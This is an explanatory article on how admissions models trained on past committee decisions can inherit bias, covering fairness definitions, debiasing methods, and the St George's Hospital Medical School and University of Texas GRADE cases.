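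Removing race also made results for individual applicants less stable. The researchers retrained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the past applications. The top pool always had room for 20% of applicants, but only 5% landed in it almost every time when the model left out race, compared with 9% when it included race.

The training decisions came from years when the university could legally consider race, so a model that imitates them could arguably carry affirmative action forward. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with waitlisted and admitted applicants grouped under one label. Minority applicants made up only 21% of this combined group, which suggests that race had mattered less for the waitlist. Deleting race from the data still reduced diversity and barely changed test scores.

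The experiment measured whose applications would be read first, and the effect on final admissions could be smaller. In the field experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), admissions staff used a model's scores only to direct their attention and made every final decision themselves. The university's selectivity also matters. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, modelled American admissions from 2012 to 2020 and found that race policies had less effect at less selective colleges.

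### Training a model against an adversary

Another approach leaves the proxies in the data and penalises the model for using them. In adversarial debiasing, one model predicts the historical decision while a second, the adversary, tries to work out the sensitive attribute from the first model's output. The first model is trained to make

(its own prediction penalty) − λ · (the adversary's penalty)

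as small as possible. It does well by matching past decisions while leaving the adversary with little to go on. The number λ sets how much the second aim counts. Unlike unawareness, this method needs each past applicant's sensitive attribute during training.

In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) tried it on applications to the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine. One dataset had 4,442 applications from 2021 and the other had 26,243 from 2018 to 2024, with about 140 attributes each. The label came from the final score human readers gave each application. The sensitive attributes were low income and being the first in the family to attend college. Both models were Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn curves where ordinary neural networks learn single weights. After each round of training,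 the program raised λ if the groups' results were still too far apart.

To measure fairness, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague divided the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, so that 100% means equal rates. On the smaller dataset, this ratio rose from 21–32% to 86–90% for low-income applicants, depending on the training procedure, and from 19–27% to 90–93% for first-generation applicants. The corrected models agreed with the readers' label about 75% of the time on the smaller dataset and 82% on the larger one. The study compared this accuracy only with that of other corrected models, so it is unclear how much the correction reduced accuracy.

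Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups' past admission rates differ. A theorem shows that if a model admits both groups at exactly the same rate, its error rate, averaged across the two groups, must be at least half the difference between their past rates. For the simulated committee, which admitted 72% of men and 50% of women, that means at least 11%. But "error" here means disagreement with the committee, and the correction is meant to produce some disagreement. A harder problem is that equal rates remove the whole gap between the groups, including any part that comes from relevant qualifications.

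### A criterion that every unaware model meets

Wang and colleagues propose a standard for direct discrimination, counterfactual equal opportunity, that avoids this problem by comparing applicants with the same qualifications. It requires that changing S while holding A fixed leaves the chance of admission unchanged. They proved that, in their causal graph, a decision meets this standard exactly when no arrow runs from S to the decision. A model that never receives S therefore meets it, though they found that another method that meets it predicts more accurately.

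The model based on type of school also meets this standard. A man and a woman from the same type of school get the same probability of admission, so changing only the applicant's sex has no effect. Yet the model preserves 12.8 points of the committee's 20-point preference for men, through an attribute unrelated to merit. If it instead used an attribute that 99% of men and 1% of women had, it would preserve 96% of the preference and still meet the standard.

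This happens because the definition treats everything in A as a qualification. Someone has to decide beforehand which columns are qualifications, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics. Removing the school flag would solve the problem in this example but would not correct the inflated weight on grades, since grades belong in the model and the extra weight applies equally to men and women with the same grades.

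Wang and colleagues also tested an unaware model, which omits gender and race, on income data. They first calculated how much predictions would change, on average, if people moved from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one and their other attributes stayed the same. The change was 2.5 percentage points for the ordinary model and zero for the unaware one. When they let the other attributes change as their causal model predicted, the change was 16.2 points for the ordinary model and still 14.8 for the unaware one.

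## What happened when admissions offices automated their past decisions?

St George's Hospital Medical School in London and the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin each built software to imitate their own selectors, then used it on real applicants for years. At St George's, an official inquiry found discrimination against women and applicants from ethnic minorities. Nobody appears to have audited the Texas scores by sex or race, so the argument there relies on what we can infer from the model's coefficients.

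### The scoring program at St George's

In the 1980s St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Staff rejected roughly three-quarters of them on the written application alone, and about 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so the initial screening decided most outcomes. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, set out to automate this screening. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to do the same. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

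Franglen wrote the scoring rules by hand instead of fitting a logistic regression, and kept adjusting them until the program's scores resembled the selection panel's gradings. In *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) put the correlation at 90–95% by 1979. Adjusting rules by hand is cruder than maximum likelihood, but under both methods the test of a rule is how well it reproduces the selectors' choices. The program and the assessors graded the same applicants in 1979, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

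The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name. Women lost 3 points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a single application in November 1986. He noticed questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen while William Evans, a junior administrator, was processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the entry to a woman who was not white, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and the same applicant would have got an interview as a white man but a rejection as a woman who was not white. The 18-point difference matches the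 Commission's figures of 15 points for race and 3 for sex.

Evans had changed S on the form while holding A fixed. This takes seconds with a program but is nearly impossible with a committee, because assessors who have already read a file cannot read it afresh under a different name. Franglen walked in while the two men were talking. By Collier's account, Franglen answered "It used to be worse" when Collier told him the program was illegal.

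Evans had already raised the matter in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential. Staff who reviewed the program also found the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, took the case outside the school, and the Commission began its inquiry.

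### What the Commission found

In 1988, the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year might have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin, or at most about 240 people over the four years in which the program did the screening. Many more women and minority applicants must have lost points, but a fixed deduction changes the result only for people near the cut-off.

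Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had only copied a bias that the selectors already had. The correlation with the panel's gradings is weak evidence for this. Suppose a panel grades entirely on merit, and a program copies its grades exactly, except that it takes a full standard deviation off one applicant in ten. That is a severe penalty: it would drop an average applicant below about 84% of the pool. If the penalised applicants are otherwise like everyone else, the program's scores still correlate with the panel's at

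1/√(1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.96

So a program could have passed the school's test while applying a racial penalty that the panel never used. To rule this out, the school needed to compare the two sets of grades for minority applicants separately. Franglen's explanation is better evidence than the test that the program inherited its bias. He defended the rules on names and birthplaces by saying that they came from past admissions. Collier also blamed the behaviour of the staff whose decisions the program replicated.

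To outsiders, St George's looked more diverse than most of its rivals. Lowry and Macpherson noted that 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. That 12% was counted among students sitting final examinations between 1982 and 1984, who would have applied before the program took over the screening. Minority students also got in through clearing, the national round in which universities fill their leftover places after examination results are out. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reported that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come this way, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Many minority students had evidently got in on their grades after missing out earlier.

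Counting minority students could not have revealed the program's discrimination, because nobody knew how many minority applicants there had been. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form. Many staff at St George's did not know what the program contained. The Commission also recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what any program they use contains, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage of selection.

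The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. St George's said it had not known that the program used race. It scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught because the preference was written into its program. Human assessors with the same preference would not have left a 15-point rule as evidence.

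### GRADE at the University of Texas

The Texas system, GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator), was a logistic regression trained on past admissions decisions. In the early 1990s the computer science department received about 200 doctoral applications a year, and at least two faculty members read each one. The number of applications then almost tripled. Waters, a graduate student in the department, and Miikkulainen, a professor there, estimated in *GRADE* (2013) that the old process would by then take 700 hours of faculty time a year.

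Waters and Miikkulainen trained the model on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. Its inputs were each applicant's grades, test scores, previous universities, research area and preferred supervisor, along with 50 numbers summarising the vocabulary of the recommendation letters. They grouped grades and test scores into bands so the model could learn that a good score helps much more than a poor one, but an outstanding score helps only a little more than a good one. They left out personal statements, which did not improve the predictions, and publications and awards, which they could not reliably extract from the files.

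In 2013 the model scored 588 new applicants on the committee's 0-to-5 scale. It classed 27 as likely admissions, 148 as possible admissions and 413 as likely rejections. Reviewers had to do a full review only for the 148 possible admissions. For everyone else, they checked the score, looking for things the model could not take into account, and did a full review if they disagreed with the score. A check took about four minutes and a full review about twenty. Seven in ten applicants therefore normally got a quick check of a low score, though the committee still made every final decision.

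The department cut full reviews per applicant from 2.06 in 2011 to 0.62 in 2013, a drop that Waters and Miikkulainen give as 71%. They estimated that reviewing took 145 hours, compared with the 549 it would have taken under the old process.

GRADE was only slightly more accurate than a model that rejected everyone. It predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, compared with 84.4% for rejecting everyone, a difference of about 16 applicants out of 588. (The paper gives 92 admissions and 546 rejections, which add up to 638, but its percentages fit 496 rejections, so 546 is probably a misprint.) The model was much better at recognising weak applications than strong ones. It could identify about half of the rejected applicants while flagging almost nobody whom the committee admitted.

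Even these figures may overstate how well GRADE predicted independent judgement, because reviewers in 2013 could see its scores. Reviewers in a 2012 trial worked without the scores, but the paper gives no accuracy for that year. When the model and a reviewer disagreed, the model usually gave the lower score. The biggest gaps were for applicants whom the model scored 1 or 2 and a reviewer scored between 2 and 4. Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that some of these applicants had publications that were missing from the model's data. To correct such a score, a reviewer had to notice the mistake during a four-minute check.

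### How GRADE scored an applicant's university

GRADE's most direct link to past decisions was a column for the applicant's previous university. The files contained 714 institutions, too many to give each its own coefficient. Waters and Miikkulainen gave each university a number instead, calculated from how the committee had treated its earlier applicants. A raw admission rate would be unreliable, since a university with a single successful applicant would score 100%. They therefore blended each record with a starting assumption:

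estimated admission rate = (α + admitted) / (α + admitted + β + rejected)

The constants α and β act as counts of imaginary past applicants, α admitted and β rejected. Waters and Miikkulainen set them so that an unfamiliar university would start with the admission rate of universities that had sent only one or two applicants. The model used the estimate as log-odds, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the true rate. This average is ψ(α + admitted) − ψ(β + rejected), where ψ is the digamma function, which is similar to the logarithm. The table shows the results for α = 1 and β = 9.

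| The university's record | Estimated admission rate | Value in the column |
|---|---|---|
| No past applicants | 10% | −2.7 |
| 10 applicants, 4 admitted | 25% | −1.2 |
| 10 applicants, none admitted | 5% | −3.5 |

This column had one of the largest weights in the model. Suppose the committee had unfairly rejected ten strong applicants from a historically Black university. An eleventh applicant from there would score 2.3 units lower in this column than an applicant from the university in the second row, however good their own record. GRADE also used a faculty survey that sorted universities into elite, good and other, so the professors' opinions entered the model that way too.

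The model may have given the column too much weight. With 714 institutions and 1,467 applicants, many universities had sent only one or two people, so an applicant's own result could make up much of their university's record. During training, the column would then partly reveal the decision the model was learning to predict. The usual remedy is to leave each applicant out of their own university's count, but Waters and Miikkulainen do not mention doing this.

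### Does a zero weight show that the committee was fair?

Waters and Miikkulainen looked for bias by giving the model columns for gender, ethnicity and national origin, all of which received a weight of zero. They took this to indicate that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit". The result supports a much weaker conclusion, partly because of how they fitted the model.

GRADE used L1 regularisation, which means that the computer looked for the coefficients with the smallest value of

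(prediction penalty) + λ · Σ |βj|

The second term penalizes each coefficient in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 427 columns and only 1,467 applicants, some penalty is sensible because the model would otherwise fit many chance patterns. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so GRADE used 58 of its 427 columns. Graduate grades were among the attributes that got no weight.

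In an ordinary logistic regression with a column for sex, the errors for women add up to zero. The L1 penalty relaxes this requirement. A coefficient stays at zero as long as

| Σ (y_i − p_i)·x_ij | ≤ λ

For a column that marks women, the sum is the number of women the committee admitted minus the number the model predicts without using gender. The constant λ is therefore the largest gap, in applicants, that leaves the coefficient for gender at zero. Suppose λ is 10 and the model predicts that 47 of 300 women will get in. If the committee admitted only 37, about a fifth fewer than predicted, the coefficient is still zero. Waters and Miikkulainen chose λ by testing which value gave the best predictions on applications held back from training. A value that gives good predictions can easily be too high to detect discrimination of this size.

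A strong bias would have been easier to detect. If the committee had halved women's odds of admission, the model in this example would predict about 43 admitted women without using gender, but the actual number would be 26. The shortfall of 17 exceeds the tolerance, so gender would get some weight unless another column accounted for the difference. GRADE's zero weight on gender is some evidence against a direct penalty on women that severe.

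The sample was also small, which would limit any method. With 300 women among the 1,467 applicants and about 16% of applicants admitted, even an unpenalised estimate would have a margin of error of at least 0.35 in log-odds. If the estimate were zero, women's true odds of admission could still be 30% lower than those of similar men, or 40% higher. For an ethnic group with 45 applicants, the margin is about 0.83, so with an estimate of zero the group's true odds could be less than half those of similar applicants.

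Correlated columns cause a different problem, because one can take over another's effect. The model already had each applicant's residency status and university, which together reveal a good deal about national origin. If the committee marked down applicants from a certain country, that country's universities would have poor admission records, and national origin might add little to the prediction. The L1 penalty pushes the model further toward using the university instead. Going from −3.5 to −1.2 in the university column changes the log-odds by 2.3 for each unit of coefficient, while a yes-or-no column for national origin changes them by 1. Unless the software rescaled the columns first, the model could use the university to make the same adjustment with less than half the penalty.

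A preference for men in one research area and for women in another could also average out to a coefficient of zero. Even if the true coefficient was zero in every area, that would mean only that the committee treated men and women with the same recorded attributes alike, and those attributes need not measure merit. In the model, recommendation letters with words such as "best" and "award" raised an applicant's chances, and letters with "good" and "class" lowered them. If professors describe equally able men and women in different terms, a committee that trusts the letters will treat them differently without considering gender.

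It would have been more informative to estimate the gender coefficient without a penalty, publish its margin of error, and compare the average scores of men and women with similar records.

### Why the department stopped using GRADE

Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until late 2020, when Waters and Miikkulainen gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland. The day before the talk, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised the system on Twitter, and the post spread widely. During the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because of "the potential to encode bias". According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), a spokesperson then said that changes in the data and software had also made GRADE increasingly difficult to maintain.

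The two explanations are compatible, and the spokesperson dated the decision to early 2020, months before the public criticism. But neither statement gave figures on how GRADE had treated different groups. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias then at Cornell, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that GRADE had apparently not been audited for such differences.

Other critics argued that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommendation letters carry gender bias because referees more often call women "caring" than "trailblazing". Both objections are about proxies, so giving gender zero weight doesn't resolve them. Musthafa also complained that letters and personal statements exist to help applicants whose grades don't do them justice, and that GRADE took away this help. This is partly right, because although reviewers could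 still read everything, the model reduced the letters to word patterns and ignored the statements. The list of things to look for during a quick check also left out the statement.

Miikkulainen replied that bias had not been a mainstream topic in AI in 2013 and that he and Waters had tested for it as well as they could. "We found that the process did not add biases," he told The Register, citing the zero weights. Lowry and Macpherson said much the same about the program at St George's, where the problem was the bias already in the system.

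Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, doubted that human checks were much protection. He said a reviewer who hears that an algorithm has rated someone poorly will read the file differently. He also thought Texas had kept using the committee's 2013 biases ever since. It isn't clear whether the department retrained the model each year, and the university declined to answer The Register's question about using applicants' data to retrain it. Retraining might not have helped much, because the newer decisions came from committees that had seen GRADE's scores.

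By the time the department stopped using GRADE, it was receiving more than 1,200 applications a year, about twice as many as when it introduced the system. Miikkulainen said there were no plans to replace GRADE with another algorithm.

### Admissions software in 2025 and 2026

Universities still have the workload that led St George's and Texas to automate. In one year, Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications, each with four short essays, for 7,000 places. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025) describes the AI essay reader that the university introduced that autumn after three years of development. Two people used to score every essay. Now one person and an AI model score it, and a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The model was trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. Virginia Tech says it uses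 the model only to confirm human scores.

The two-point rule should catch gross errors, but it could miss the kind of bias found at St George's. A model that consistently marked one group a point too low would rarely trigger another reading. A model that had picked up the human reader's prejudice would rarely trigger one either, because their scores would agree.

Most of the other tools in Gecker's account do narrower jobs. Georgia Tech uses AI to enter the transcripts of transfer students, and Stony Brook University has tested summaries of essays and recommendation letters. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI to produce "data points" about essays and transcripts, and drew heavy criticism after its student newspaper reported that the software was assessing grammar and style. At the California Institute of Technology, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about their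 research projects, and faculty review the recordings. Gecker doesn't report that any of these universities trained a model on its past admissions and rejections, as Texas did.

Nobody seems to know how many universities use AI in admissions. An official of the American association of admissions counsellors told Gecker that its use was too new to measure. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to find out how and how widely colleges use AI in admissions, and how they make sure that the results are accurate and treat applicants impartially. In its letter, the committee noted that some colleges say publicly that AI only supplements human review, while other reports suggest that some use it, or are considering using it, for final decisions. Its chairman, Tim Walberg, said he hoped the answers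 would help determine "whether Congress should act" (Mitchell, 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*).

An earlier congressional request dealt more closely with training data. In October 2025 Grassley, Jordan and colleagues (2025), who chair the Senate and House judiciary committees and their antitrust subcommittees, wrote to EAB, a company that sells enrolment services to colleges. They asked which of its products use algorithms for admissions, who created each algorithm, what data it was trained on and which colleges use it. They were concerned that competing colleges might use shared software to coordinate prices and admissions, but the answers would also help anyone checking whether a product imitates past decisions.

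In a guide to evaluating applications with AI, the American advocacy group Student Defense (2026) warned that such tools can "introduce or amplify bias". It recommended that a person be accountable for every decision and that colleges disclose their use of AI before anyone applies. The guide illustrates its principles with hypothetical scenarios, so it adds no new cases to St George's and GRADE. A second report from the group, *Students at Stake*, followed in September. It lists bias among the main risks and urges colleges to ask what problem they want to solve before they buy a product, according to *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026).

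The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, goes further and advises them to run a yearly audit for bias in the output of any AI system they use in selection. The audit can compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, only if the school has recorded each applicant's sex or ethnicity, and St George's had no record of its applicants' race.

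## Why does an accurate imitation violate equal opportunity?

Researchers use "equal opportunity" for two different standards. Counterfactual equal opportunity requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if they had been the other sex. An accurate copy of a committee that favours men always violates this standard. Statistical equal opportunity requires that deserving men and deserving women be admitted at the same rate. Whether a copy meets this second standard depends on who counts as deserving. If the deserving applicants are the ones the committee admitted, a perfect copy meets it.

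### Changing one entry on the form

Definition 1 in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* gives the counterfactual standard. Let D(s, a) be the decision an applicant would receive if their sex were s and their qualifications were a. For an applicant who actually has sex s and qualifications a, and for any other sex s′, the standard requires

P(D(s, a) = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(D(s′, a) = 1 | S = s, A = a)

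The left side is the applicant's actual chance of admission, and the right side is the chance they would have if their sex alone were different. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues renamed the standard "equal counterfactual opportunity", which makes it harder to confuse with the statistical one.

A fitted model violates this standard whenever its prediction depends on sex. The program computes an applicant's chance, f(s, a), from the entries s and a alone. If we change s to s′ and leave a unchanged, the chance becomes f(s′, a), whoever the applicant is. The two sides of the definition are therefore equal only if f(s, a) = f(s′, a), and this must hold at every value of a. In a logistic regression, that happens only when βS is exactly zero, because σ is strictly increasing.

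We can check this counterfactual claim from the model's formula, or by retyping the entry and watching the score change, as Evans did at St George's. Most other counterfactual claims rest on assumptions about how applicants' lives would have gone. Showing that a committee violates the standard is harder, because the committee may have seen something that the files leave out.

Applicants A and B, the woman and the man who both scored 85, have predicted admission probabilities of 67% and 84%, so changing A's recorded sex would raise her chance by 17 percentage points. Applicant C, the woman who scored 65, has a chance of about 57% under the committee's rule. The standard allows the gap between A and C because it comes from their scores. If the university changed the recorded sex of every woman in the pool but kept her score the same, the women's average prediction would rise from 50% to about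 72%.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model admits both A and B, so an auditor who tested only these two records would miss the violation. But the model rejects a woman with a score of 40 and admits a man with the same score.

### Equal rates among the deserving

Hardt and colleagues define the statistical standard. Let T be 1 for people who deserve a favourable decision and 0 for everyone else, and let D be the decision they get. The standard requires

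P(D = 1 | T = 1, woman) = P(D = 1 | T = 1, man)

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of deserving people in a group who receive a favourable decision.

Hardt and colleagues tested the standard on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, where T was 1 for people who did not default on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. A single cut-off made Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify for a loan than their white or Asian counterparts. Separate cut-offs for each group could equalise these rates while keeping 92.8% of the lender's maximum profit, compared with 99.3% for the single cut-off. The standard suits this problem because T records borrowers' behaviour rather than the lender's opinion of them.

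A decision rule can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 60, and that 80% of deserving men but only 70% of deserving women reach that score. The rule ignores sex, so it meets the counterfactual standard, but it fails the statistical one because the rates differ. If 80% of deserving women score at least 55, the university could equalize the rates by lowering the cut-off for women to 55. The rule would then meet the statistical standard but fail the counterfactual one, because it would admit a woman who scores 57 and reject a man with the same score.

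In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) sort fairness definitions into two families. One limits disparities between groups, and the other limits the influence of characteristics such as race and sex on decisions. They criticize both families and prove that if a college values academic preparation and diversity, common definitions from either family almost always lead to policies that the college could improve on both counts. They advise arguing openly about the trade-offs instead of adopting a formal definition.

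The statistical standard also uses less information, since an auditor can check it with only each person's group, the decision and the value of T. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious, and they constructed two situations that no oblivious test can tell apart. In one, the best score relies on group membership or on a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it relies on wealth, which directly affects loan repayment and differs between groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but the statistics are identical in both. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim object to the statistical standard for the same reason and propose a causal approach.

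### Marking the copy against the committee

Hardt and colleagues introduce their standard with "admission to a college" and repaying a loan as examples of a favourable outcome. A university that followed the admission example literally would use the committee's past decisions as T, so its test would miss the committee's bias.

Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply, and the committee admits 80 of the men, 60 of the women and no unqualified applicants. A model copies every decision.

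| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted by the committee, and by the copy | 80 | 60 |
| Copy's true positive rate, measured against the committee's decisions | 100% | 100% |
| Copy's true positive rate, measured against qualification | 80% | 60% |

The copy perfectly meets the statistical standard of equal opportunity when it is measured against the committee's decisions. The committee rejected 40 qualified women and 20 qualified men, but they don't count against the copy because the labels mark them as unqualified.

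*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a formula for converting between the real and apparent rates when the labels are correct for everyone the decision-maker accepts. The apparent rate is the real rate multiplied by the number of truly qualified people and divided by the number labelled as qualified. This gives 80% × 100/80 = 100% for men and 60% × 100/60 = 100% for women. The larger the share of a group's qualified applicants the committee rejects, the further the group's apparent rate is above its real rate.

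A fairer model would look worse on this test. Suppose 100 unqualified men and 100 unqualified women also apply, and a new model admits everyone the committee admitted plus 20 of the qualified women the committee rejected. Qualified men and women now have the same 80% chance of admission. But the model's accuracy, measured against the committee's decisions, falls from 100% to 95%, because each of those 20 women counts as a mistake. The model also appears to favour women, since it admits 14% of the women the committee rejected and none of the men the committee rejected.

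*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the biased ruler effect and measures it in programs that outline regions of a picture. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels for one group, then compared the programs' accuracy between groups. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of celebrities' faces, the accuracy gap measured with the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured with the clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

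*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* changed only the training labels, relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training models. The group's true positive rate fell sharply, and by considerably more than when the researchers removed members of the group from the training data. The drop was large on a dataset of incomes and one of medical images, but smaller on one based on census surveys. A university that has only its committee's decisions can't make this comparison because it has no clean labels.

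Hardt and colleagues warned that the target "might in itself be unreliable or biased" and that meeting their standard does not prove a model fair.

### Calibration and separation

Real models don't copy every decision correctly, so they usually fail the statistical standard even when T is the committee's decision. Liu and colleagues explain why using two properties that a set of predictions can have.

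Calibration within groups means that, in every group, the committee admitted a share p of the applicants to whom the model gives probability p. If a calibrated model gives some men and some women a 70% chance of admission, the committee admitted 70% of those men and 70% of those women. Ordinary fitting tends to produce calibration because the prediction with the smallest penalty is the committee's actual admission rate.

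Separation means that, among people with the same outcome, the predictions don't depend on the group. The men and women the committee admitted should have the same distribution of predicted probabilities, and so should the men and women it rejected. For yes-or-no decisions, separation is also called equalized odds. It includes statistical equal opportunity and adds the same requirement for people with T = 0.

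A model that has learned the simulated committee's rule exactly is perfectly calibrated for both sexes but far from satisfying separation. Its average predictions are as follows.

| Committee's decision | Average prediction for women | Average prediction for men |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 54% | 74% |
| Rejected | 46% | 68% |

The model's predictions are higher, on average, for the men the committee rejected than for the women it admitted. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model admits all of the men the committee admitted but only 62% of the women the committee admitted.

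Liu and colleagues proved that the best possible predictions must violate separation by at least a certain amount. They measure the violation as the average distance between a group's mean prediction and the mean for everyone with the same outcome. This distance is at least

(share of the variation in outcomes that the records leave unexplained) × (average distance between a group's admission rate and the overall rate)

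For the simulated committee, sex and test score leave 88% of the variation unexplained, and each group's admission rate is 11.2 percentage points from the overall rate of 61.2%. Multiplying 88% by 11.2 points gives 9.9 points, which matches the actual size of the violation. A model that fits less well may violate separation less, but the possible reduction shrinks to zero as the model's penalty approaches its minimum. So when the groups' admission rates differ and the outcomes are partly unpredictable, a violation is unavoidable once the model fits well enough.

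The same pattern appeared in data on 48,842 people, where logistic regressions predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were close to calibrated by sex and race, even without the sensitive attribute as an input. With more training data, the models moved closer to calibration, but the violation of separation did not shrink.

Earlier theorems had shown that a score can't have both properties unless the groups have equal rates of positive outcomes or the predictions are perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reviews these results and extends them to longer checklists of fairness criteria. The earlier results became well known through a dispute about a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants. The company behind the score replied that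 it was calibrated by race, which was compatible with ProPublica's finding.

### Why a perfect copy escapes

The perfect copy in the 80/60 example has both properties, even though the committee admitted men and women at different rates. This is possible because the copy predicts every decision correctly, which makes the first factor in the bound of Liu and colleagues zero, and therefore the minimum violation zero as well.

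A model can copy a committee's decisions perfectly only if the files determine every decision. For example, a committee might admit every man who scores at least 50 and every woman who scores at least 70, and reject everyone else. A model can learn this rule and reproduce all of the committee's decisions. Measured against those decisions, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both sexes. But it violates the counterfactual standard, because it rejects a woman with a score of 60 and admits a man with the same score.

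When the committee's decisions serve as T, consistent discrimination therefore looks better than erratic discrimination. The simulated committee's decisions are partly random, so no model can copy them perfectly, and its imitator fails the equal opportunity test. If the committee favored men with no randomness in its decisions, the imitator would pass. Neither result measures how the model treats equally qualified men and women.

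### Why calibration is no defence

A university might point out that its model is calibrated for both men and women, as the maker of the reoffending score did for race. That would show that the model's predictions match how often the committee would admit applicants. Applicant A's 67% and applicant B's 85% under the committee's rule are perfectly calibrated because they are the committee's own admission rates.

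With a biased label, calibration can require unequal predictions. Suppose a committee admits a random 80% of qualified men, a random 60% of qualified women, and nobody else. If a man's and a woman's files each suggest a 90% chance of being qualified, the calibrated predictions of admission are 0.8 × 90% = 72% for him and 0.6 × 90% = 54% for her. A model that includes sex but gives both of them 63% would treat them equally but would not be calibrated.

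Calibration is also a weak requirement. A model that ignored test scores and gave every woman in the simulation a 50% chance and every man a 72% chance would be perfectly calibrated within groups. Liu and colleagues note that this is true of any model that predicts the group average for each person. They conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary, uncorrected machine learning to be fair. We clearly wouldn't expect that of a model trained on a biased committee's decisions.

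### When biased labels can still lead to the right answer

Requiring statistical equal opportunity can sometimes help even when the labels are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, a learner that must satisfy equal opportunity on the biased labels will find the most accurate rule for the true labels. In those cases, the constraint makes the model both fairer and more accurate.

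Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and half of each group have strong records. Of the applicants with strong records, 90% deserve a place, as do 10% of those with weak records. The committee judges every man correctly but rejects half of the deserving women at random. The university looks for the rule that disagrees with the committee least often.

| Rule | Disagreements with the committee | True positive rate by the committee's labels (men, women) | Actual mistakes |
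|---|---|---|---|
| Admit men with strong records and no women | 160 | 90%, 0% | 260 |
| Admit everyone with a strong record | 180 | 90%, 90% | 100 |
| Admit nobody | 400 | 0%, 0% | 500 |

Without the equal-opportunity constraint, the university would admit no women. The committee admitted only 90 of the 200 women with strong records, so rejecting all 200 produces fewer disagreements with the committee than admitting them all. Under the constraint, a university that rejected every woman would also have to reject every man, which would produce far more disagreements. The best rule that satisfies the constraint admits everyone with a strong record. It disagrees with the committee 20 more times than the unconstrained rule but makes 160 fewer actual mistakes.

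The men's labels, which Blum and Stangl assume are correct, keep the rule for women on track. This works only if there are enough men and the records are informative enough. Let r be the women's share of applicants, η the share of applicants for whom the best rule is wrong, and ν the share of deserving women whom the committee rejects. The method succeeds if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

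In the example, women make up 40% of applicants (r = 0.4), the best rule is wrong 10% of the time (η = 0.1), and the committee rejects half of the deserving women (ν = 0.5), so the sum is 0.44. If women make up no more than a third of applicants and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds unless the committee rejects every deserving woman. But if half the applicants are women, the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, and the committee rejects 80% of deserving women, the sum is −0.04 and the constrained learner rejects everybody.

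Blum and Stangl also allow for some women to be missing from the files, which adds a second inequality. If the second inequality fails, the learner admits everybody. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting. They also showed that the result still holds, within limits, when the best rule is wrong more often for some kinds of applicant than for others.

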